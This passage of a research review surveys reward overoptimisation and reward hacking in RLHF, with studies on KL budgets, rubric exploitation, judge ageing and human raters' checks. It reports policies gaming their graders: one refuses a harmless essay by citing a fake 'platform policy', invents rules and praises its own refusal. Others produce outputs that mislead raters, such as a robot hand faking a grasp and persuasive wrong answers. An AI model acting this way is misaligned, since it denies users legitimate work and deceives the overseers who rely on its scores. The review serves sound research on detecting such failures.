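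The useful budget is therefore around log(pM). Divergence beyond that brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. Because the budget is logarithmic, ten times as much data raises it by at most 2.3. For best-of-n, where KL is close to log n − 1, the useful n grows at most in proportion to the amount of data. In the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, the useful n grows only with the square root of that amount.

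Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest scorer, the height of the gold peak closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), while growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root (0.990), so the evidence for that scorer shows that growth is slow but doesn't settle its exact form. For the larger scorers, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. These fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, and the researchers leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. A developer also can't calculate a safe limit on divergence directly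 from the formula, because p is a stylised quantity with no obvious way to measure it. The rule is more useful for identifying what to doubt. Doubling a scorer's training data justifies at most another 0.7 of KL divergence, and a validation done at the old level of optimisation pressure covers little more than that level.

### A gold judge that the policy also fooled

In the 2022 experiments, problems showed up as a fall in the gold score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the gold score rose while the outputs became useless.

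Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It marked answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these marks to train two kinds of smaller judge. Non-reasoning judges give a mark immediately, while reasoning judges first write out their thinking, which they learned to do by imitating the gold judge's. The policies were three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

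With non-reasoning judges, most policies again ended with the top mark from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The outputs revealed a failure that looked like success on the curves. In one, the prompt asks for at least 350 words on which habits the writer should change to become successful. The policy refuses, claiming that "platform policy" forbids writing text. It then adds a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct and helpful, and an invented rule that bans exactly what the user requested. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs and found that the policy followed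 this strategy consistently.

The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulative outputs, which the researchers had added after seeing some in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to describe this particular trick, but it still worked.

GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training, also gave high scores. It compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The second policy's outputs contained fake end-of-text markers and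 extra "requirements" that its own answer met. The policies trained from the other two base models did not score as high, so the outcome is not inevitable.

This is almost purely a case of shared error. Judges that learned to reason without imitating the gold judge, like the non-reasoning judges, produced policies that the gold judge scored poorly. Plausibly, imitation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, and the policy found a weakness that worked on both. The result also bears on a caveat from Gao and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that their curves left out deliberate manipulation of the scorer because their models were too weak for it. Whether or not its behaviour counts as deliberate, this policy, with 8 billion parameters, learned a manipulation that worked on a much larger judge.

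The episode is encouraging for human checking. A reader needs no expertise, and only a few seconds, to see that a refusal to write a harmless essay is not a good essay. Here a brief look at a modest sample worked better than having a strong model grade everything. The check had to come late enough, though. If the sudden climb marks the point where the policy learned its strategy, as Liu and colleagues suspect, a reader at step 500 might have noticed little wrong.

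### Rubrics, and which part of the score is false

A rubric lets researchers see which criteria a grader gives undeserved credit for. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

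Their main measure looks only at what the policy has just learned. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject does not count as rejected, so the measure is conservative.

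| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader run in medicine, the panel unanimously judged nearly two thirds of the policy's newly earned credit to be false. A test before training would have given little indication of this. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly credited only 10%. The two-thirds and 10% figures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how training pushes a policy towards the errors that a grader makes only occasionally on ordinary answers.

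Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In roughly a third of them, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In another third, the grader inferred something that the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. A person working through a rubric in a minute or two could easily make all of them too, although the study did not test this. If so, a quick check using the same rubric would repeat many of the grader's errors.

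#### When the same judges reverse their verdict

The strong grader removed most of the false credit, but the rubric itself was also flawed. When panel models judged by the rubric, they preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong grader in medicine on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

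Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to avoiding errors and other undesirable content. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain with differently weighted rubrics.

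It is unclear whether the verdict reached with the rubric or the one reached without it is correct. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, offers some support for the trained policy, whose score under the strong grader rose through to the final checkpoint. But HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on what an answer contains, so it may have the same fault as the training rubric. Judges without a rubric have biases of their own, but language models are better known for favouring long answers than short ones, so their preference for the untrained policy's shorter answers is harder to dismiss. Human raters who are given the training rubric as a checklist are likely to repeat its omissions. Asking some of them which answer is better, without the rubric, could reveal the reversal at no extra cost, provided that they have time to notice the factual errors.

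#### A warning that needs no judge

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, let it write ten answers per prompt, and compared how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

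The gap is normally negative because the answers were written with the rubric in view. At −0.2, each token is about 1.2 times as probable with the rubric as without it. A gap near zero means the policy now answers much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score over training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had stopped improving. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, or when a human check is most worthwhile. The gap can't reveal faults in the rubric, because it measures how far the policy has absorbed that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred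 the untrained policy. Each setting also had only one training run.

#### Direction, timing and knowing what to look for

When a grader and a gold judge disagree, one of them may just be stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the size of the gap between their scores and looks at whether the two score curves diverge during training. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, but it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. In the paper's medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The same reasoning favours several quick checks over one at the end, as long as the raters' errors stay constant. This is not guaranteed, and Yang and colleagues concede that a gold judge's errors may also change as the policy changes.

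Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria left out, the average gold score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 in science than with all the criteria. Peak scores barely changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so the method mostly slows the decline. Without it, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which a person would notice at a glance, and in science every late answer ran to the length limit.

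In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL, in which they deliberately gave the scorer a known fault. A second judge adds a bonus whenever an answer shows a chosen feature, such as particular words, a reassuring tone, a fixed three-part format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier where the feature already correlated with good answers, and shortcuts of that kind are also the hardest to recognise.

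Five of the researchers then labelled 120 outputs from four of the runs without knowing which stage of training each came from. Any two of them gave the same label, on a three-point scale, 85% of the time. They knew which feature to look for and had practised on examples, so their agreement shows that people can consistently recognise a shortcut described to them, but not that they would discover an unknown one. The automated detectors that Wang and colleagues tried had no such description. A monitor that judged each of 16 training steps separately, using three outputs per step, missed the problem in three of the six runs. Agents that could compare early outputs with late ones found it in all six. Like the monitor, raters who see only the final policy's outputs can't compare them with earlier ones. Mixing in some outputs from before optimisation would let them do so.

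### Predicting failure before optimisation

It would take much less work to recognise a fragile scorer before training anything against it, for instance by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied such accuracy tests. They trained ten scorers on data with different shares of the labels deliberately reversed, and used each scorer in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. Accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in results under best-of-n and 41% under reinforcement learning, and scorers of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. Real scorers have systematic biases as well as random errors, so accuracy may predict less in practice than it did in this study.

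Wen and colleagues got the best predictions for reinforcement learning when the test answers were pairs of a very good and a middling answer, and for best-of-n when they were pairs of a middling and a poor one. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further into the range of high scores, so the scorer has to be accurate in that range.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that how well a test predicts overoptimisation can depend almost entirely on the test's design. They worked in mathematics, where a correct answer replaces the gold scorer, and measured overoptimisation as the area between a scorer's own best-of-n curve and the true one. Across 14 published scorers, they compared this measure with results on 16 kinds of test. One test set human-written solutions against wrong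 answers from an early GPT-4, and its results explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in overoptimisation. The human solutions were about half as long as typical machine-written ones, so a scorer could tell the two apart without checking any mathematics. Another test used three correct and three incorrect answers from assorted models and required the scorer to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. Its results explained between 84% and 94% of the variation.

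That supports testing scorers in advance, at least where correctness is clear-cut. Still, the tests that best predicted overoptimisation did not always best predict a trained policy's performance, and Kim and colleagues advise against treating the measure as a goal in itself. A correlation across scorers also shows only which ones tend to hold up under optimisation.

The usual figure can be badly misleading, as the judges in Liu and colleagues' study show. Agreement is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

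| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge beforehand | Policy's gold score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement produced a policy that failed, while a policy with a high gold score came from the judge with the lowest agreement. That high score was not a good result, because the policy got it by refusing to answer.

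#### How trained judges age

A judge that passes a good test today may do worse on next year's models, even if nobody optimises against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair had a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question from the same model. On competition-style mathematics, all nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

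Part of that loss might arise because good models' mistakes are harder to spot. A fairer measure of ageing is how much a judge improves on the new answers if it trains on new answers too. This improvement ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the newer answers judged the older ones fairly well. Singh and colleagues also found that judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

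These losses are small compared with those in the optimisation experiments, where the policy's outputs shift toward whatever raises the score. But they occur without optimisation pressure, so a developer who uses a judge only to monitor a product should still retest it whenever the underlying model changes.

### What a gold scorer leaves out

These simulations measure a weaker scorer's errors against a gold score, which, like a hurried rating, reflects both true quality and errors of its own. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem as the main limitation of their work. Their labels could differ from what people want, for instance because human labellers choose an answer that only appears to match their intent, and the simulation does not capture the overoptimisation that could result. A falling gold score is therefore reasonable evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one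 may reflect either improvement or an error that both scorers share.

Using several judges from different companies helps only if their errors differ. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as much as experts agree with one another. They still treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth, and do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the graders.

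The gold scorer also has no deadline. It processes a whole lease or program, as thoroughly on the thousandth output as on the first. Of these studies, Liu and colleagues' came closest to testing a time limit, in an experiment that varied how much a trained judge wrote before scoring. Judges that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens reached agreement of 80, 86 and 89 with the gold judge, and policies trained with the briefest judge showed more reward hacking. But the experiment limited the judge used in training, not the one doing the checking, and the longest deliberation led to the invented usage policies.

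People under time pressure make different mistakes from a stronger model. A rater with one minute per summary may never reach clause 31 of a lease, which a model would have read. But the same rater would not accept a refusal just because a note underneath says that refusing was correct, as a model might. A gold curve therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a quick human check would detect.

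## Experiments in which human raters exposed a failing scorer

In several experiments, people rather than a gold scorer judged a policy's outputs after optimisation, and their judgements contradicted the learned scorer's. These experiments are the best evidence that a fairly quick human check can expose a failing scorer.

### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy before their scorer's ratings became useless. They trained a series of policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the scorer, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. After light optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries more often than before. After heavier optimisation, they preferred them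 less often than the scorer predicted, and eventually the scorer's ratings became anti-correlated with human preference. Simulations with gold scorers later reproduced this rise and fall.

The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the researchers' two final policies. Nobody needed expertise to reject its summaries. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge included "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and, later, "pls halp". All eight published samples contain the phrase "negatively effecting". Six mention an attempt at compromise, though none of the matching reference summaries do. Stiennon and colleagues note that the samples still convey the rough gist of the posts, so raters asked only whether a summary was on topic might have accepted them.

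Some of this was predictable from the scorer. The researchers also tested their scorers on pairs in which one summary was deliberately worse. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, they added "What should I do?" to the reference summary. The 1.3-billion-parameter scorer preferred the version with the added question about two thirds of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter scorer did so about a quarter of the time. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where people often do want advice, so the smaller scorer may have learned to treat a request for help as a sign of a good summary. All eight samples from the over-optimised policy end with a plea, but that policy had trained against an earlier scorer of the same size as the smaller one, so the connection is only suggestive.

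Human raters' preferences also showed that learned scorers withstood optimisation better than ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. In best-of-n selection with n up to 2,048, human preference peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the learned scorers, and at a much lower level.

### How often raters agree

The individual judgements behind these curves are noisy. Across the training data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. Most of the noise therefore came from the difficulty of the task rather than careless labellers. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

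A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 72% implies that q, the probability that a labeller is right, is about 0.83. The majority of three such labellers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth equally reliable person 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar increase, from 72% to 77% agreement with the researchers, when they took the majority of three labels. But the model assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, so a high agreement rate does not rule out shared error.

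Agreement was lower when both summaries came from the optimised policy.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers | Labeller and 6.7B scorer | Labeller and ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B policy before optimisation | 69% | 71% | 58% |
| 6.7B policy before optimisation | 71% | 70% | 57% |
| 6.7B policy after optimisation | 60% | 62% | 50% |

ROUGE fell to chance, while the scorer kept some predictive power. But the labellers' agreement with each other fell by about as much as the scorer's agreement with them, although the 60% figure has a standard error of six points. On all three sets, the scorer predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. The scorer's lower agreement at this level of optimisation is therefore not good evidence that it had failed, because the comparisons had probably become harder.

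In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that agreement between labellers depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two outputs. In the same data set, 22 labellers split evenly over two summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Only the winning summary mentioned that he was separated from his wife. Gooding and Mansoor also trained four scorers on 2,000 comparisons each, selected by how far labellers had agreed. The most accurate scorer was trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels, rather than on those with the most agreement.

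Human raters are therefore most reliable where the failure is most severe. They had little trouble recognising the failure of the policy at a KL divergence of 250. Near the peak of the curve, where a developer has to decide whether to stop, neighbouring policies produce summaries of similar quality and individual judgements are much less reliable.

### Essays rewritten to please a model

Optimisation pressure can also build up within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model judged each essay against a rubric, giving written feedback and marks from 1 to 10. A second copy rewrote the essay in response, and the two repeated this for five rounds.

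The researchers then hired 23 raters, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They first tested the raters on essays of known quality. Three raters marked each essay using the same rubric as the judge, and no rater saw two essays from the same series of rewrites.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, its marks for the originals were similar to the human raters' marks. Its marks then rose well above the raters' and stayed high, while the raters' marks fell for the final rewrite. Both sets of marks kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, such as depth and style, the raters saw either no improvement after the first rewrite or a decline in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its own rewrites, but the failure was milder because the raters' marks rose in the later rounds too.

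One published series shows how marks can rise without much improvement. The original essay, about learning to lead a school choral-speaking team, ends with a joke about reaching the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection on leadership, so the writing model added two sentences after the joke saying that the experience had taught the importance of building trust. The judge then raised the essay's mark for depth from 7 to 9. A rater who had never seen the judge's request would just see a moral added to an essay that had already ended.

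Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 mark each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and feedback. These marks stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore mark the essays much as people did, and the inflated marks arose from the exchange between judge and writer. The researchers hypothesise that two copies of one model, working from the same conversation, come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer produces essays that the judge overrates. The separate judge did not see that conversation, and it gave the writer no feedback to adapt to.

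The judge's marks were significantly inflated only when judge and writer saw the same number of previous rounds, and sharing three rounds caused more inflation than sharing one. When one of them saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between judge and raters was not statistically significant, although with 23 essays per setting a modest gap could have gone undetected. The judge could see earlier drafts in every version of the experiment, so a tendency to reward essays for following its own advice would not easily explain this pattern.

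A developer can easily copy part of this design by running the judge again without the history. This will not always be enough, because in the study by Liu and colleagues the policy's invented usage rules also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training.

### Nine scorers tested by public vote

The most direct test of a scorer is to train a policy against it and ask people whether the policy has improved. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine published scorers. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each scorer to select the best answer to every prompt and a second answer to reject. They trained one policy per scorer on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

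The nine policies and three unmodified models went on Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days. Five of the nine policies ended with a higher rating than the model they started from, four of them clearly. The other four ended below their starting model by less than the margin of error. The largest scorer, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy. The best policy gained 38 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means users would prefer it to the starting model about 55% of the time.

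Frick and colleagues had picked popular scorers that did well on RewardBench, a standard test in which scorers choose between fixed pairs of answers. Among these nine, higher RewardBench results went with lower human ratings after training. Other measures did better:

| Measure taken before training | Relation to human ratings after training |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 16,038 individual human votes | Strong (correlation 0.77) |
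| The same accuracy, in a scorer's weakest categories | Slightly stronger (up to 0.80) |
| Accuracy in telling correct answers from incorrect ones | Positive but weaker |
| Ranking 20 whole models in the right order | Almost none |
| RewardBench | Negative |

Ranking whole models averages over thousands of answers, so a scorer's errors on particular prompts cancel out. Training uses the scorer's individual choices, so those errors matter. Frick and colleagues similarly argue that the weakest category is important because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

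With only nine scorers, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared dozens of measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is. DPO also applies fairly mild pressure, because the policy learns from answers that the starting model wrote rather than searching for new ones. The votes in the best-performing test and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena, so a shared taste for certain styles could account for part of the correlation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with this test fell slightly, while those for the correctness tests did not change. Public votes also become less trustworthy once developers optimise for them.

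Professional raters overturned an automatic ranking at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025), published before the human evaluation, warned that its automatic results might favour systems that generate several translations and choose among them with an automatic measure, much as in best-of-n selection. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reported that it did considerably worse than the top systems when professional annotators assessed the translations. The reversal is consistent with the warning, but the rankings do not establish how the system got its high automatic scores.

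### Human checks on rubric-trained policies

Research on rubric training now often includes a human comparison of the policy before and after training. The most demanding example is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), who trained a 30-billion-parameter policy to write research plans of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the starting policy graded the plans against rubrics that other models had extracted from published papers. For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts each compared a plan from the trained policy with one from the starting policy. The experts had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

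The experts preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of comparisons overall. On separate questions, the trained policy won 77% of the time on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. The grader used in training missed this weakness. Its marks for cost and effort kept improving during training, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the plans as getting worse in this respect. The experts' answers confirmed the stronger model's earlier warning.

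The experts saw only plans from step 100 of training. Around step 120, the stronger model's scores began to diverge from the grader's overall scores, which kept rising, and this helped Goel and colleagues choose the earlier checkpoint. The human result therefore supports the policy at step 100 but provides no evidence that the grader stays reliable under further optimisation.

Even with 45 minutes, the experts' individual verdicts were noisy. They were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals, 31 times for the trained policy and twice for the starting one. If three people had each picked the trained policy's plan at random 70% of the time, they would have agreed on it for about 34 goals and on the starting policy's plan for about 3. The experts as a group clearly favoured the trained policy, but one expert's preference did little to predict the others' preferences between the same two plans.

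Other checks have been much lighter. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind comparison on 100 science questions. The annotator preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the untrained model's 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 cases marked unsure. In the 72 cases where both the annotator and the rubric judge, GPT-4o, chose one answer over the other, they agreed 69 times. This is limited support for the judge, because one that always chose the trained policy would have agreed at least 66 times. The annotator also saw a reference answer, which helps to catch factual errors, and the titles of the rubric's criteria, which may draw attention away from anything the rubric leaves out.

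In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert annotators compared answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The majority of annotators favoured the trained policy in 51% of cases and the untrained one in 9%, and the rest were mostly or entirely ties. The majority of four language models favoured the trained policy in 63% of cases and the untrained one in 13%, so people saw no difference more often than the models did. The paper describes this comparison as a diagnostic check rather than a definitive evaluation. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies reward hacking in image generation, included a human evaluation on 30 prompts, with one of its authors as the only annotator.

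### Why raters caught the failures

In the summarisation experiment, raters had time to read everything. The posts had at most 512 tokens, or about 400 words, and the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues report that about 65,000 comparisons took "thousands" of hours, which implies at least about two minutes each. An ordinary reader can finish the longest post and both summaries in roughly that time. No rater had to stop before reaching a decisive sentence, such as clause 31 in the lease example. Before seeing the post, raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

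These quick judgements depended on extensive preparation. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers on shared examples, explained disagreements to them, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. A developer who hires untrained raters cannot assume the same 77% agreement with careful judgement.

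Labellers compared every policy's summaries with the same kind of human-written reference, so a fall in how often they preferred the policy's summaries pointed to a change in the policy, provided that their own standards held steady. Beating a reference is evidence of quality only if the reference is good. On news articles, to the researchers' surprise, labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers examined 143 of these judgements and looked closely at the 20 with the strongest preference for the opening sentences. The labellers were right to reject these references, since 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. At the 2025 translation conference, human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so beating one is no longer strong evidence of quality there.

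Raters who have not seen earlier versions, such as those who marked the essays, have no reason to credit a writer for following advice. Detectors in the CHERRL experiments did better when they could compare early and late outputs, but they were looking for an unknown shortcut, whereas the essay raters were judging quality. A developer can do both by first collecting blind ratings of early and late outputs in random order, then showing the two sets side by side to people who look for what has changed.

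The raters could also recognise these failures, because misspelt complaints, an unnecessary moral and superfluous steps in a research plan are all visible to a suitable reader. If the raters had made the same errors as the scorer, the training would have looked successful. The 51% to 9% verdict from non-expert annotators could reflect better answers, more persuasive ones or both. To find out which, researchers need questions whose correct answers they know and the raters do not.

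## Experiments in which optimised outputs misled raters with limited time

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early case in which contractors compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

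The announcement gives no viewing time for this task, and the paper behind it leaves out the robot hand. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues did report, contractors watched clips of a second or two and answered within seconds. More time would probably not have protected raters from this trick, because a hand around an object and a hand in front of it look much the same from one camera angle. Raters needed information about depth, which the white lines provided.

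Clip length matters more for another failure in the same project, in which the researchers trained the scorer only on comparisons from the start of training instead of collecting new ones as the policy changed. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. A program made the comparisons in this test, so the scorer failed without any human rater being misled. But a rater who saw a 1.7-second clip of such a rally, the length used for these games, would have seen a good return of the ball. The researchers also instructed contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, so even a suspicious rater would have had no grounds to mark the rally down.

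Anecdotes like these don't show how often raters go wrong. Measuring that takes tasks with an answer key that the raters cannot see.

### A reading task and a programming task

Wen and colleagues used two such tasks, with about 150 hours of human rating. The reading task drew on QuALITY, a data set of questions about long passages. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer. The researchers paired this answer with the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it. A rater who was given the passage, the question, both answers and the argument then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read in full, so raters only had time to search it.

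In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Raters had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs.

The raters were better than those a developer could usually get for a quick check. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each practised on ten arguments, and the researchers kept the 35 who did well enough. In particular, they dropped those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept ten, after removing some for cheating or carelessness.

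Raters were also paid more for correct verdicts. On reading questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, they gave their confidence as well as a verdict, and earned between $1 and $9. This second scheme still rewarded raters for picking the right side, but they always earned the most on average by claiming certainty. A rater who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting to being unsure. The recorded confidence levels therefore mean little, and the researchers warn against treating them as probabilities.

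The researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise policies in three settings. Two used the reading task and started from Meta's Llama-2-7B. One of these used a task-specific scorer trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments by humans and GPT-4. The other used a general scorer trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, which cover all kinds of questions.

There was too little human data to train a scorer for programming, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate one. Raters in a pilot study had tested each program on an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so the rule rewarded the policy, which started from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, for passing the two easiest hidden tests for each problem. The rule's correlation with human raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and only 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts. The rule therefore imitated a quick human check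 well, including its failure to detect anything that simple inputs do not reveal.

### More approval without more correct answers

For each task, raters judged outputs from before and after optimisation on 250 questions. They did not know which policy had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. The ratings changed after optimisation, although correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings.

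| | Reading, task-specific scorer | Reading, general scorer | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 outputs | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Extra correct outputs approved, per 100 outputs | −5 | 1 | 0 |

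The last two rows follow from the first two if correctness stays the same. Approving an extra wrong output adds one approval and one error, while approving an extra correct output adds one approval and removes an error. The number of extra wrong outputs approved is half the sum of the rises in approvals and errors, and the number of extra correct ones is half the difference. In programming, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs. With the task-specific scorer, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, and their error rate of 58.5% was worse than random guessing.

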